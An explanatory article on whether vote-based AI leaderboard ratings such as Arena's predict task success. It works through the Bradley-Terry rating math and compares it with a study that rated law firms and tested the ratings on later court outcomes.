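# Do Arena Ratings from Human Votes Predict AI Task Success? A Comparison with Law Firm Rankings Tested on Court Outcomes

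## What arena ratings measure and what it would mean for them to predict success

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. Arena computes a rating for each model from millions of these votes and publishes the ratings as a leaderboard. The site began in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and now also sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies. That business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

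Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena* after about a week of voting. It covered nine openly available models and 4,700 votes. By November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard alone covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Other leaderboards rank models that make images or video, search the web or build websites.

An arena leaderboard records what voters preferred, but many people consult it to learn something else, such as which model will fix their software or get a medical fact right. Arena's *FAQ* encourages this use by telling users that each vote helps make the leaderboard "more reflective of real-world model performance." Whether votes provide that information is an empirical question that needs to be stated carefully.

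### From a prompt to a rating

In each comparison, called a battle, the user types a prompt (any question or instruction) and two anonymous models answer it side by side. Arena supplies neither the questions nor a marking scheme. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding research paper, explains that Arena works this way because it is much easier to ask many different people which of two answers is better than to get them all to apply one grading standard. Arena's *How It Works* asks users only to decide which answer "best fits your needs."

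The user can vote for either answer, call a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting until one model does better. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), picks new models for the next response. Votes cast after the user sees the names do not count toward the rankings.

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One model answers in a single sentence that gives a number of days. The other gives a different number, with a friendly opening and five bullet points. The user votes for the second answer. The vote counts as a win for the second model in the rating, whatever the user's reason and whichever number was correct.

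Arena chooses which models to pair in each battle. Its rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require at least one model in every battle to be publicly available and at least 20% of battles to be between public models only. The other battles can include unreleased models, which appear under codenames while their developers test them. Arena also turns 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May 12, 2026, it has counted the resulting votes, which come from people who did not set out to compare models (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). These battles tend to involve longer and harder prompts. Voters in them also favored the answer on the left, a bias that Arena estimates and removes when it computes the ratings.

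Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model in which each competitor has a single number for its strength and the chance of winning depends on the difference between two competitors' strengths. Arena fits the model by finding the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. It then reports them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance.

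The differences at the top of that scale are small. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board in late November 2026 with 1,527 points, 7 more than the model in second place, which amounts to winning about 51% of battles between the two. Even the model in fifteenth place, 34 points behind, should win about 45% of its battles against the leader. Sampling error also makes the order uncertain, so Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank. Arena's *ranking method* defines the spread as the range from the best to the worst place a model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores.

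Ratings of this kind are also purely relative. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would change none of the forecasts, so the scale has no pass mark. If all 427 models got a question wrong, voters could still prefer some of the wrong answers to others, and the ratings would reflect those preferences. Users can vote that "both are bad", but a Bradley-Terry strength cannot record that both models failed. Ties are also hard to interpret. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the prevailing practice as treating a battle like a chess game, in which a draw adjusts both players' ratings. A draw in chess is some evidence that the players are well matched, but a user may call a tie simply because the question was so easy that any model could answer it.

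### What would count as success

Task success means doing the work correctly, as measured by a test, a fact check, an expert's standard or a result in the world, rather than by how much voters like it. A plumber's repair, for example, succeeds if the pipe stays dry, whether or not the customer liked the plumber.

To test whether ratings predict success, a researcher has to choose an independent outcome, called the criterion, to compare them with. For plumbers, it might be the share of repairs that need no second visit within a year. Any criterion is open to dispute, and this one favors plumbers who take only easy jobs. Much of the disagreement about AI leaderboards comes from disagreement about the criterion.

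Predictive validity is how well a rating forecasts a criterion that wasn't used to compute it. If neighbours rate the town's plumbers in January, and the best-rated plumbers have the fewest repeat visits by December, then the ratings have predictive validity for repeat visits, though they may have none for price. A leaderboard's validity can therefore be judged only against a specific criterion.

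Held-out prediction tests a model by fitting it to some results and using it to forecast others that were left out of the fitting. For example, an analyst might fit plumber ratings to the jobs done from January to September and then forecast how the jobs from October to December turned out. A model will usually match the jobs it was fitted to fairly well, flukes included, so the analyst needs the later jobs to check whether it captured any patterns that last.

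A forecast also has to beat the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs across all competitors. If 95 of every 100 plumbing repairs hold, someone who predicts that every repair will hold is right 95% of the time. A rating that predicts repairs with 95% accuracy therefore adds nothing to that guess.

Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, on a scale from -1 to 1. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give -1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. A common version, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four plumbers form six pairs. If the neighbours' list and the repeat-visit list disagree only about which of the top two plumbers is better, five pairs agree and one disagrees, so the correlation is (5 - 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Two lists can therefore have a fairly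 high correlation and still disagree about who is best, which matters to a customer who only hires the top plumber.

### Three meanings of "the rating predicts performance"

The narrowest claim is that ratings predict future votes. A model rated 100 points above another should win the user's vote in about 64% of their future battles. Arena's founders, Zheng and colleagues, compared the win rates implied by their first ratings with the actual win rates and found that the ratings predicted them "relatively well." They used the same votes that had produced the ratings, so this tested how well the ratings fit those votes, not whether they predicted new ones. In slides from 2024, Chiang and colleagues described the Bradley-Terry strengths as coefficients for "win-prediction" and named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate measure.

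A broader claim is that, across models, higher ratings go with higher success rates. The evidence would be a rank correlation between the leaderboard and some criterion, such as scores on a test with known answers. This claim could be true simply because models have improved at nearly everything since 2023, so almost any sensible measure will place a new model above an old one. The bottom six models on the November 2026 text board are all from the original nine. A strong correlation over the whole list would therefore be unsurprising, and it would not show whether the order of the top ten, which is what most buyers look at, matches the models' success rates.

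For a person with work to do, the most important claim is that the rating picks the better model for their task. An average over everyone's prompts can mislead them, because the gap between two models depends on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 sample prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% of those on movie recommendations. (The judge was another version of GPT-4, not human voters, and 30 prompts is a small sample.) No single rating gap can be right for both topics. GPT-4 was still ahead on every topic listed, so a user who followed the overall ranking would have chosen the better model each time, though sometimes with very little benefit. The overall ranking can pick the wrong model when two models are close overall and each is better at different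 things, and most models at the top of the current board are close. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead shrinks to 1 point when Arena counts only prompts about software and IT.

An invented example shows that arena ratings can predict votes without predicting task success. Four models answer questions about income tax. The voters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so they choose the answer that sounds more assured. Model A sounds the most assured, followed by B, C and D, and their ratings are 1,300, 1,200, 1,100 and 1,000. These ratings imply that A will win 64% of new battles against B and 76% against C. The next month, A wins almost exactly those shares because the voters' taste has not changed. An accountant then marks the answers and finds that A was right 60% of the time, B 70%, C 80% and D 90%. The ratings predicted the votes almost perfectly, but their rank correlation with success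 is -1, so anyone who picks the top-rated model for help with a tax return gets the least accurate of the four. No statistical refinement of the ratings would reveal this problem, because the votes do not record which answers were right.

Real voters are surely better than that. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check the answers from a sample of battles and then state their own preferences. The original voters agreed with these experts 72% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. In this sample, GPT-4-Turbo beat a much weaker model whoever judged, but it won 81% of the time with the voters and 87% to 89% with the experts, so careless voting made its lead look smaller than it was. Random errors shrink a lead in this way, but more votes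 will still produce the right order. If errors favor one style of answer, as in the tax example, they can reverse the order, and more votes only make the wrong order look more certain. Much of the dispute over vote-based ratings is about which kind of error is more common.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, conclude that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how models perform in long and consequential tasks. The evidence they cite concerns private testing by developers and unequal access to Arena's data. This gives reason to doubt that the contest is fair, but showing that voters reward persuasion over correctness would take a direct comparison of votes with outcomes. There is also a reasonable case for using votes, because for many complex tasks, as Chiang and colleagues point out, a definitive right answer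 is hard to establish and sometimes does not exist. Someone who asks for a birthday poem is the best available judge of the result, so their vote comes close to being a direct measure of success. Arena has also begun to look beyond votes. For example, Agent Arena, a leaderboard launched in June 2026, draws on what happens while models carry out longer jobs.

Law offers a useful comparison because the same family of models has been tested there on court outcomes. Mojon, Mahari and Lera (2025), in *Data-driven law firm rankings to reduce information asymmetry in legal disputes*, treated 60,540 US civil lawsuits as games between the plaintiff's law firm and the defendant's, fitted an extended Bradley-Terry model to the results, and found that the ratings forecast later cases better than reputation rankings did. Clients care about the result of a lawsuit itself, whereas a vote on Arena is a judgement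 about an answer, usually made before the user has done anything with it. The contrast is imperfect, since clients also care about settlements, cost and speed, as Stanford Law School's *When Reputation Isn’t Enough* acknowledges, and some Arena users know the right answer before they ask. How much the difference matters depends on how often voters notice that an answer is wrong, and on what they do when they cannot tell.

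## How the Bradley-Terry model turns wins into ratings

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, devised the Bradley-Terry model in the late 1920s to rate chess players. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it independently in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this history and lists later uses in wine tasting, journal citations and the study of animal behavior. Each use turns a record of who beat whom into one number per competitor.

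### The formula and the fit

Write s_i for the strength of competitor i. The model gives the chance that i beats j as

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(s_i - s_j)))

Two equally strong competitors each have a 50% chance of winning. As the gap grows, the favorite's chance rises toward 100% without reaching it. The odds that i beats j are exp(s_i - s_j), so odds multiply along a chain of competitors. If A is a 1.5-to-1 favorite over B, and B is a 1.5-to-1 favorite over C, then A must be a 2.25-to-1 favorite over C, which is a 69% chance. Hamilton and colleagues show that this multiplication rule implies the Bradley-Terry model. The rule also produces forecasts for competitors that have never met, which is useful on a leaderboard with hundreds of models.

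Any proposed set of strengths gives each recorded result a probability, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood, which the fit makes as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log-likelihood = sum over all i and j of w_ij × log P(i beats j)

Here w_ij is the number of times i beat j. At the maximum, every competitor's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. So for a fixed schedule of battles, the ratings depend only on each competitor's total wins, not on which opponents it beat.

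Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A beats C in 69 of 100. A then has 129 wins, B has 100 and C has 71. Zermelo found the strengths by repeating one calculation, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, set out alongside newer methods. Write g_i for exp(s_i) and start with every g equal to 1. Then keep replacing each competitor's g with

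(wins of i) / (sum over opponents j of n_ij / (g_i + g_j))

where n_ij is the number of battles between i and j. On the first pass, A gets 129 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1.29, B gets 1.00 and C gets 0.71.

*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), which describes an arena for AI agents that operate computers, converts each strength s to the Elo scale by multiplying it by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.72, and adding 1,000. On this scale, the first pass puts A 44 points above B, and B 59 points above C. The gaps are 59 and 70 after the second pass and 68 and 70 after the fourth, and they settle at about 70 points each. With B at 1,000, A is at 1,070 and C is at 930. These ratings imply that A beats B 59.9% of the time, B beats C 59.9% of the time, and A beats C 69.1% of the time, which matches the record almost exactly.

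The Bradley-Terry model doesn't always produce finite, unique ratings. If a new model wins its first 20 battles, raising its strength always makes that record more probable, so its best-fitting rating is infinite. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford showed that ratings are finite and unique exactly when, for every way of splitting the competitors into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. Two groups that have never met fail this condition, and their ratings aren't unique because raising or lowering all of one group's ratings by the same amount doesn't change the forecast for any battle that took place. To prevent these problems, Kovuru and Jannu add a small penalty that pulls strengths toward zero. They also withhold an agent's fitted rating until it has had 30 battles, because the penalty, not the data, determines the rating of an agent that has never lost.

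Even when Ford's condition holds, the results determine only the differences between ratings, because (s_i + c) - (s_j + c) = s_i - s_j for any constant c. Someone therefore has to choose a reference point for the scale. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena compar:IA, sets the average rating to 1,000. Arena's researchers Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe their own rescaling as "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

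This limit would remain even if voters judged perfectly, always choosing the correct answer when only one of the two was correct and tossing a coin otherwise. On an easy set of tasks, one model might be right 95% of the time and its rival 85%, independently of each other. On a hard set, the figures might be 15% and 5%. In both cases, the better model would win 55% of battles and lead by 35 rating points, so a buyer who saw only the ratings couldn't tell whether both models were usually right or usually wrong.

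### Elo updates and full fits

People often call arena ratings "Elo scores", but Elo's method is a different way of estimating strengths under the same model. After each game, it moves the two players' ratings by

K × (result - predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. Kovuru and Jannu's version lowers K from 48 for a new agent toward 12 for an established one. Fang and colleagues explain that each update is a small gradient step that increases the Bradley-Terry likelihood of a single game's result.

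Elo updates ratings after each game, so the order of games affects them. Suppose two players start at 1,000, with K fixed at 48, and each beats the other once. The player who wins the first game rises to 1,024, then drops about 27 points for losing as the favorite and finishes at about 997. The other player finishes at about 1,003. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to both games at once rates the players equally, whatever the order.

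For the same reason, an Elo rating never stops changing. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this both a benefit and a drawback, because the rating adapts when the competition changes but doesn't settle on a true value when there is one. Chess players improve and age, so recent games deserve more weight. There is less reason to give recent votes more weight when an AI model stays the same after release, although voters and their prompts can change. Arena adopted the full Bradley-Terry fit in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025).

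The Michigan researchers also compared rating systems by fitting each one to part of two sets of votes, one from Chatbot Arena, and checking its rankings against win rates in the rest. Glicko, which is related to Elo and common in e-sports, gave the most consistent results, especially when some models had many more comparisons than others. Bradley-Terry could also be accurate, but only when the comparisons were evenly spread across models.

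Arena's published method compares some pairs of models more often than others, favoring those whose results will reduce uncertainty most. To compensate, it divides each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair. If one pair meets ten times as often as another, each of its votes counts a tenth as much. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula for this weighting. In the long run, the weighting affects the ratings only if the Bradley-Terry formula is false, because the ratings are then a compromise that depends on how much each pair counts.

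### Ties, intervals and added terms

The formula allows only wins and losses, so analysts must decide how to handle ties. They often count a tie as half a win for each side. *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for answers based on scientific papers, does the equivalent by copying every vote and splitting the copies of each tie between the two models. Fang and colleagues list older models by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson that treat a tie as a separate result.

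How ties are counted can change ratings noticeably. Say A wins 50 battles against B, loses 30 and ties 20. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives a score of 60 to 40, which puts A 70 points ahead. Dropping the ties leaves 50 to 30, a lead of 89 points. Kovuru and Jannu also enter votes that both answers are bad as ties, because they express no preference, and keep a separate record of the label. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, leave these votes out of their analysis of Arena votes.

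Confidence intervals show how much a rating might have differed with another sample of votes. One way to compute them is the bootstrap, which refits the model on many new sets of battles, each drawn at random from the original set with repeats allowed. *What Wins a Vote?* uses 1,000 such draws. LMArena, as Arena was then called, replaced the bootstrap with a direct formula in Arena-Rank, the open-source fitting code it released in December 2025.

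Kovuru and Jannu show that when two agents play only each other, n times, the 95% interval for their rating gap extends at least 681/√n points to each side. That minimum is about 68 points after 100 games and 22 after 1,000. By this formula, two models 7 points apart, like the top two on Arena's text board in November 2026, would have to meet at least about 9,500 times before the interval excluded equal ratings. A full leaderboard also draws indirect evidence from each model's battles against other models. Games between evenly matched models are the most informative, and one that the favorite has a 90% chance of winning provides only about a third as much information.

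Kovuru and Jannu also give an invented example with five agents and 211 votes. The top agent is rated 1,140 (interval 1,073 to 1,206) and the second 1,050 (interval 988 to 1,111). The intervals overlap, but when the researchers repeatedly draw ratings at random from within this uncertainty, the top agent comes first 97% of the time. Overlapping intervals therefore don't mean that two models are equally likely to be better. Arena's rank spread is deliberately cautious. To find a model's best possible rank, Arena sets that model's score at the top of its interval and every rival's at the bottom.

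These intervals usually assume that votes are independent, but one person may cast many of them and bring the same tastes to each. Kovuru and Jannu recommend grouping votes by judge, which can widen the intervals. If only three judges had cast the 211 votes in their example, they would publish no interval. Outside researchers often can't make this correction for Arena. The public votes that Moondra and colleagues analyzed, for example, don't identify the voter. Rankings can also depend on very few votes, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports. An interval describes the effect of random resampling, so it can be narrow even when removing a few particular votes would change which model ranks first.

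Analysts can also add terms to the formula for anything besides strength that affects who wins. The basic version is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(s_i - s_j + b × x)))

where x describes the battle and the fit estimates b together with the strengths. In sport, x might record which team is playing at home. The law firm model has a term for the advantage of being the defendant, and Arena's style control has terms for length and formatting.

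In May 2026, Arena added two terms for the votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles. One removes the left-hand bias. The other corrects for the advantage a model had when it came from the same organization as the model used earlier in the conversation. For example, if a user spent several turns with a Google model and then saw one answer from another Google model and one from a different company's model, the Google model would have a better chance of winning than its strength warranted. Arena made both corrections on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

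Suppose, for example, that the left-hand answer wins 52% of battles between equally good models. The fit can correct for this with a position term worth 14 points, so the two models keep equal ratings. Random placement would mostly even out this bias anyway, because each model appears on the left about half the time. Chance doesn't even out the same-organization bias in the same way, because a company whose models people often choose for ordinary chats would benefit from it more often than a little-used rival.

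A term added to the model can correct only for something that someone has recorded, and votes alone don't record whether an answer is correct. In July 2026, Arena began to supply that information with a leaderboard that combines votes with checks of factual accuracy.

### When preferences run in circles

As long as Ford's condition holds, the fit returns a rating for every model, whether or not the formula describes the votes. If, among the same three models, A instead beat B 70 times in 100, B beat C 70 times in 100, and A beat C only 59 times in 100, the win totals would still be 129, 100 and 71, so the ratings would not change. But the forecasts would now be wrong by about 10 percentage points for all three pairs, and the leaderboard would not show the error.

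Results can also form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 times in 100, then every model has 100 wins and the same rating. Bradley-Terry then predicts 50% for every pair instead of 60%. No other ratings could match all three results, because no single order can put A above B, B above C and C above A. As Fang and colleagues point out, n competitors have n(n - 1)/2 separate win rates, and Bradley-Terry describes them with n - 1 numbers. For the 427 models on Arena's text board, that means 426 numbers for 90,951 pairs.

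A crowd's majority preferences can form a circle even if every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds of the crowd prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Equal ratings would describe these voters poorly, because none of them thinks the models are equally good.

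### When voters want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the fit measures when voters disagree. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the voter's income, the voter's goal, or a lapse of attention. They proved that if every pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks the options by their Borda count, which here is an option's average chance of beating each of the others.

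The result follows because the fit makes each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins, as described earlier. With an even schedule, a stronger model always has more predicted wins than a weaker one, so the order of the strengths must match the order of the average win rates. Even when the Bradley-Terry formula is false, the order of the arena ratings can therefore still be read as the order of average win rates against this field of models, with these voters and these prompts.

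The theorem depends on the even schedule. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to comparisons of possible outcomes of a robot's push. They sampled some outcomes far more often than others, and the fitted order differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 situations. Arena weights by pair frequency, which brings its fit closer to the case that the theorem covers.

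An average win rate doesn't measure how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but the students who need the grant lose a great deal when they don't hear about it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose leaving out the grant benefits 80 students by 1 point each and harms the other 20 by 10 points each. The group is 120 points worse off overall, but the answer without the grant still wins 80% of the votes and leads by 241 rating points.

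Siththaranjan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation where some options varied in quality. Most options had a fixed value between 0 and 0.8. The rest had the highest average values, but each was worth either about twice its average or nothing, with equal probability. The fitted ratings followed the Borda count, under which these risky options win only about half their comparisons and rank well below safe options with lower average values. A model that is sometimes brilliant and sometimes useless could lose rating points in the same way. The lower rating isn't necessarily a mistake, since some users would be right to avoid such a model, but it doesn't measure the average value of the model's work.

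If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options correctly by average value under mild conditions. This happens when careless voters blur the differences between models without favoring any of them. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee the right order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because groups of voters whose average values rank the options differently can produce the same set of choices.

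A model's rating depends on its opponents because its average win rate does. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, apply the Borda result to AI leaderboards and point out that seemingly irrelevant models can change the order of two others. For example, suppose only A and B compete, and A wins 55% of their battles. A ranks first. Now add C, which loses to A 60% of the time and to B 90% of the time. A's average win rate is now 57.5% and B's is 67.5%, so B ranks first, although A still wins 55% of its battles with B. This couldn't happen if the Bradley-Terry formula held for all three pairs.

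Different populations of voters can also produce the same pairwise results. Haghtalab and colleagues construct two populations choosing among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten equal groups each have a different order. Every pair of models gets the same result in both populations, so the fit produces the same ranking, with a first and f last. Anyone in the second population who tries the top three models will find their favorite. In the first population, the top three are the models that 40% of people like least, and those people's favorite is ranked last. Moondra and colleagues find strong conflicts of this general kind between language groups in Arena's votes, which a single ranking has to average over.

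### Why a perfect fit does not make a rating valid

All these failures concern how well one number per model can summarize the votes. Even if the number summarized them perfectly, the votes might not measure what a leaderboard's reader wants to know.

Shi and colleagues' robot experiment shows this with a truthful judge. A small language model had learned to predict what would happen when a robot arm pushed a cube, and its estimates of the chance of an accident were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average in new layouts. The researchers then trained it further on comparisons in which the judge saw two possible outcomes and picked the one nearer to what had happened. This Bradley-Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in any of the simulated versions of the same push. An outcome that never happened could still win a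 comparison by being closer than its rival, and the training made winning outcomes more probable.

More comparisons did not fix this error, but a method that took the judge's rule into account avoided it using the same comparisons. The test used one simulated task and one small model, and it rated outcomes, not AI models. It still shows that truthful comparisons, fitted correctly, can give the wrong answer, because being "nearer" is not the same as being "more likely".

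The same thing can happen on a leaderboard with just two models. Suppose X completes 80% of tasks correctly and Y completes 70%, independently of each other. Both are right on 56% of tasks and both are wrong on 6%. Only X is right on 24%, and only Y is right on 14%. When exactly one answer is wrong, the voter notices with probability d and picks the correct one. In all other cases the voter chooses on polish, and Y's answers are a little more polished, so Y wins 55% of those votes. X's share of all votes is then

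0.45 + d × (0.24 × 0.55 - 0.14 × 0.45) = 0.45 + 0.069d

The first product is the votes X gains when voters notice Y's errors, and the second is the votes X loses when voters notice X's errors.

| Chance that voters notice a lone error (d) | X's share of votes | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | Y leads by 35 points |
| 0.25 | 46.7% | Y leads by 23 points |
| 0.72 | 50.0% | Nearly level |
| 1 | 51.9% | X leads by 13 points |

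With only two models, a single rating gap can match any win rate exactly, so the fit is perfect in every row. But the less accurate model has the higher rating until voters notice about 72% of lone errors. At d = 0.25, roughly 900 battles are enough for the interval around Y's lead to exclude a tie.

The size of Y's advantage in polish matters as much as how often voters notice errors. If Y won only 52% of the votes decided on polish, X would take the lead once voters noticed about 35% of lone errors. If Y won 60% of them, it would stay ahead even if voters noticed every lone error, because the two models are both right or both wrong on 62% of tasks, and voters decide all of those on polish. Polish also matters more as models improve. If X were right 98% of the time and Y 97%, there would be only about 5% of tasks where one was right and the other wrong. With its original 55% share of the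 polish votes, Y would then lead however many lone errors voters noticed.

Adding a term for polish could correct the ratings if the term measured polish accurately. With Y's advantage in polish removed, X would win 0.5 + 0.05d of the votes and would lead whenever voters noticed any errors, though by only about 9 points at d = 0.25. Deciding battles by task success would be more reliable. If a battle counted only when exactly one model was right, and that model was declared the winner, X would win 63% of those battles and lead by 94 points.

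## Law firms: ratings fitted to court results and tested on later cases

In a law firm study first posted in 2024 and published in *Nature Computational Science* in October 2025, Mojon and colleagues tested whether opinions and past results predict success in court. They checked their own ratings and three published law firm rankings, one of them a poll of lawyers, against later cases.

### From written rulings to a record of wins

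The researchers began with 302,988 written rulings from Harvard's Case Law Access Project, all in civil cases from the federal district courts, where most federal lawsuits start. The rulings describe the disputes at length but have no data fields for the type of case or the winner. The researchers therefore matched 31,222 of them, by docket number and filing date, to a Federal Judicial Center database that has those fields.

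The researchers used the matched cases to train two language models built for long documents. One estimates from a ruling the probability that the plaintiff (the side that sued) won. The other sorts cases into civil rights, contracts, labor, torts (claims for harm, such as injuries) and everything else. The researchers kept only cases where the first model's probability was below 20% or above 80%, which left 205,454 cases. On matched cases held back from training, labels that passed this filter were right more than 91% of the time.

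Scanning had garbled many of the firms' names. The same firm could appear as "Putman & Putman" in one ruling and "Put-Man and Put-Man" in another, so the researchers merged names that differed by only a few characters. They also dropped every case without an identifiable firm on each side, which removed two-thirds of the cases and left 67,619.

The researchers put these cases in date order, fitted the ratings to the first 80%, and kept the rest, from about 2013 onward, for the test. Many of the 13,523 later cases involved a firm with no earlier record, so only 6,445 could be tested. Those 6,445 and the 54,095 cases used for fitting make up the study's 60,540 lawsuits.

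Most of the 54,541 firms in those lawsuits had too short a record for a reliable rating. The data used for fitting held only about three pairings (one plaintiff's firm against one defendant's firm) per firm. Mojon and colleagues removed the firms with the fewest pairings, recounted, and repeated this until there were 30 pairings per firm. That left 2,064 firms, less than 4% of the total, with 8,687 cases for fitting and 2,292 for testing. The main results describe these more active firms, although the researchers found similar patterns with cut-offs from 20 to 55. The resulting ratings could be used to forecast only about one in six of the later cases.

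### Scores, the defendant's advantage and luck

As in Arena's fit, each competitor has one score. The model also gives the defendant's firm a bonus that depends on the type of case, because defendants win 83% of the time overall. It then works in two steps. The first gives the chance that the plaintiff's firm is the favored side:

F = 1 / (1 + exp(-(S_P - S_D - e)))

Here S_P and S_D are the scores of the plaintiff's and defendant's firms, and e is the defendant's advantage. In the second step, the favored side wins with probability q, which the researchers call the valence probability:

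P(plaintiff wins) = q × F + (1 - q) × (1 - F)

If q is 1, the favored side always wins, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model with a home advantage. If q is 0.5, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever the scores.

In civil rights cases, the fitted advantage is 2.03 and the valence probability is 0.86. When the two firms have equal scores, F is 1 / (1 + exp(2.03)), or about 0.116. The plaintiff's chance of winning is then 0.86 × 0.116 + 0.14 × 0.884, or about 22%. If the plaintiff's firm scores one unit (174 Elo points) higher, F rises to 0.263 and the chance of winning to 33%. The plaintiff's firm would need a lead of 2.03 units, or about 353 Elo points, for an even chance. Because the valence probability is 0.86, no lead can raise either side's chance above 86%.

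The same calculation for each type of case gives these results:

| Case type | Defendant's advantage (e) | Valence probability (q) | Plaintiff's chance, equal firms | Plaintiff's chance, firm one unit stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 2.03 | 0.86 | 22% | 33% |
| Labor | 2.00 | 0.96 | 15% | 29% |
| Other | 1.90 | 1.00 | 13% | 29% |
| Contracts | 1.66 | 0.96 | 19% | 35% |
| Torts | 0.32 | 1.00 | 42% | 66% |

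How much skill influences a case's result depends on the gap between the firms' scores as well as on the valence probability, q. Even when q is exactly 1, two equally strong firms in a case with no defendant's advantage each have a 50% chance of winning. Mojon and colleagues take the fact that most of the valence probabilities are close to 1 as a sign that the firms' relative skill strongly influences the result, but q alone doesn't show this. How well the scores forecast later cases is better evidence of skill's influence.

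Nobody observes which side was "favored" in a lawsuit, so the fitting program estimates it. For each case, the program computes the probability that the winner had been the favored side, then updates the scores, advantages and valence probabilities to match. It repeats these two steps until the numbers barely change. To keep an unbeaten firm's score from growing without limit, the researchers add a statistical prior equivalent to giving every firm one extra win and one extra loss against a firm with a score of zero.

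The researchers tested this procedure on 80 artificial datasets whose true scores they had set. The rank correlation between the true and recovered scores averaged above 0.8, and the procedure slightly underestimated the defendant's advantages. So it works fairly well if the model is true and firms meet at random, but real firms don't, and most work mainly for plaintiffs or mainly for defendants.

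This specialization makes it hard to compare firms across the two sides. If no firm ever switched sides, adding one unit to every defense firm's score and subtracting one from every defendant's advantage would leave all the forecasts unchanged. The results then could not show whether defendants win because of better lawyers or easier cases. Only firms that work on both sides provide evidence about this, and the prior determines whatever that evidence doesn't. Comparing two defense firms avoids this problem, and that is the comparison a company facing a lawsuit needs.

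### How well the ratings forecast later cases

Always predicting a win for the defendant would be right 83% of the time. To remove this advantage, the researchers dropped defendant wins from the test cases until each side had won half, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based on the ratings were correct in about 60% of these balanced cases, according to Stanford Law School.

The published rankings did much worse:

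- The Vault Law 100 averages the prestige scores that law firm associates, who are lawyers below the rank of partner, give to firms in a survey. It did slightly worse than chance.
- The Global 200, from the legal publisher ALM, uses revenue, profits and growth in headcount. It also did slightly worse than chance.
- The Embroker Law 300 rewards things like courtroom technology, environmental sustainability and work on equal access to justice. It beat chance by less than 3 percentage points.

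The rankings' correlation with success in court was near zero.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. The researchers tested each ranking on its own set of cases because few cases involved firms from more than one list. The Vault scores date from early 2013, when the test period began, but the other two lists date from 2022. Those later lists could have benefited from hindsight, which makes their poor results more striking, though a firm can also change a lot in nine years. The published lists also cover far fewer firms than the fitted ratings, so their accuracy figures are less certain. A result just below 50% therefore doesn't show that prestige harms a firm's chances.

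The 60% figure may understate how much information the ratings contain. The researchers predicted a plaintiff win only when the plaintiff's firm led by more than the full defendant's advantage, but they had already removed most of that advantage from the test by dropping defendant wins. Reducing the defendants' share of wins from 83% to 50% lowers the log-odds of a defendant win by about 1.6 units, so under the model the required lead should have been about 1.6 units smaller.

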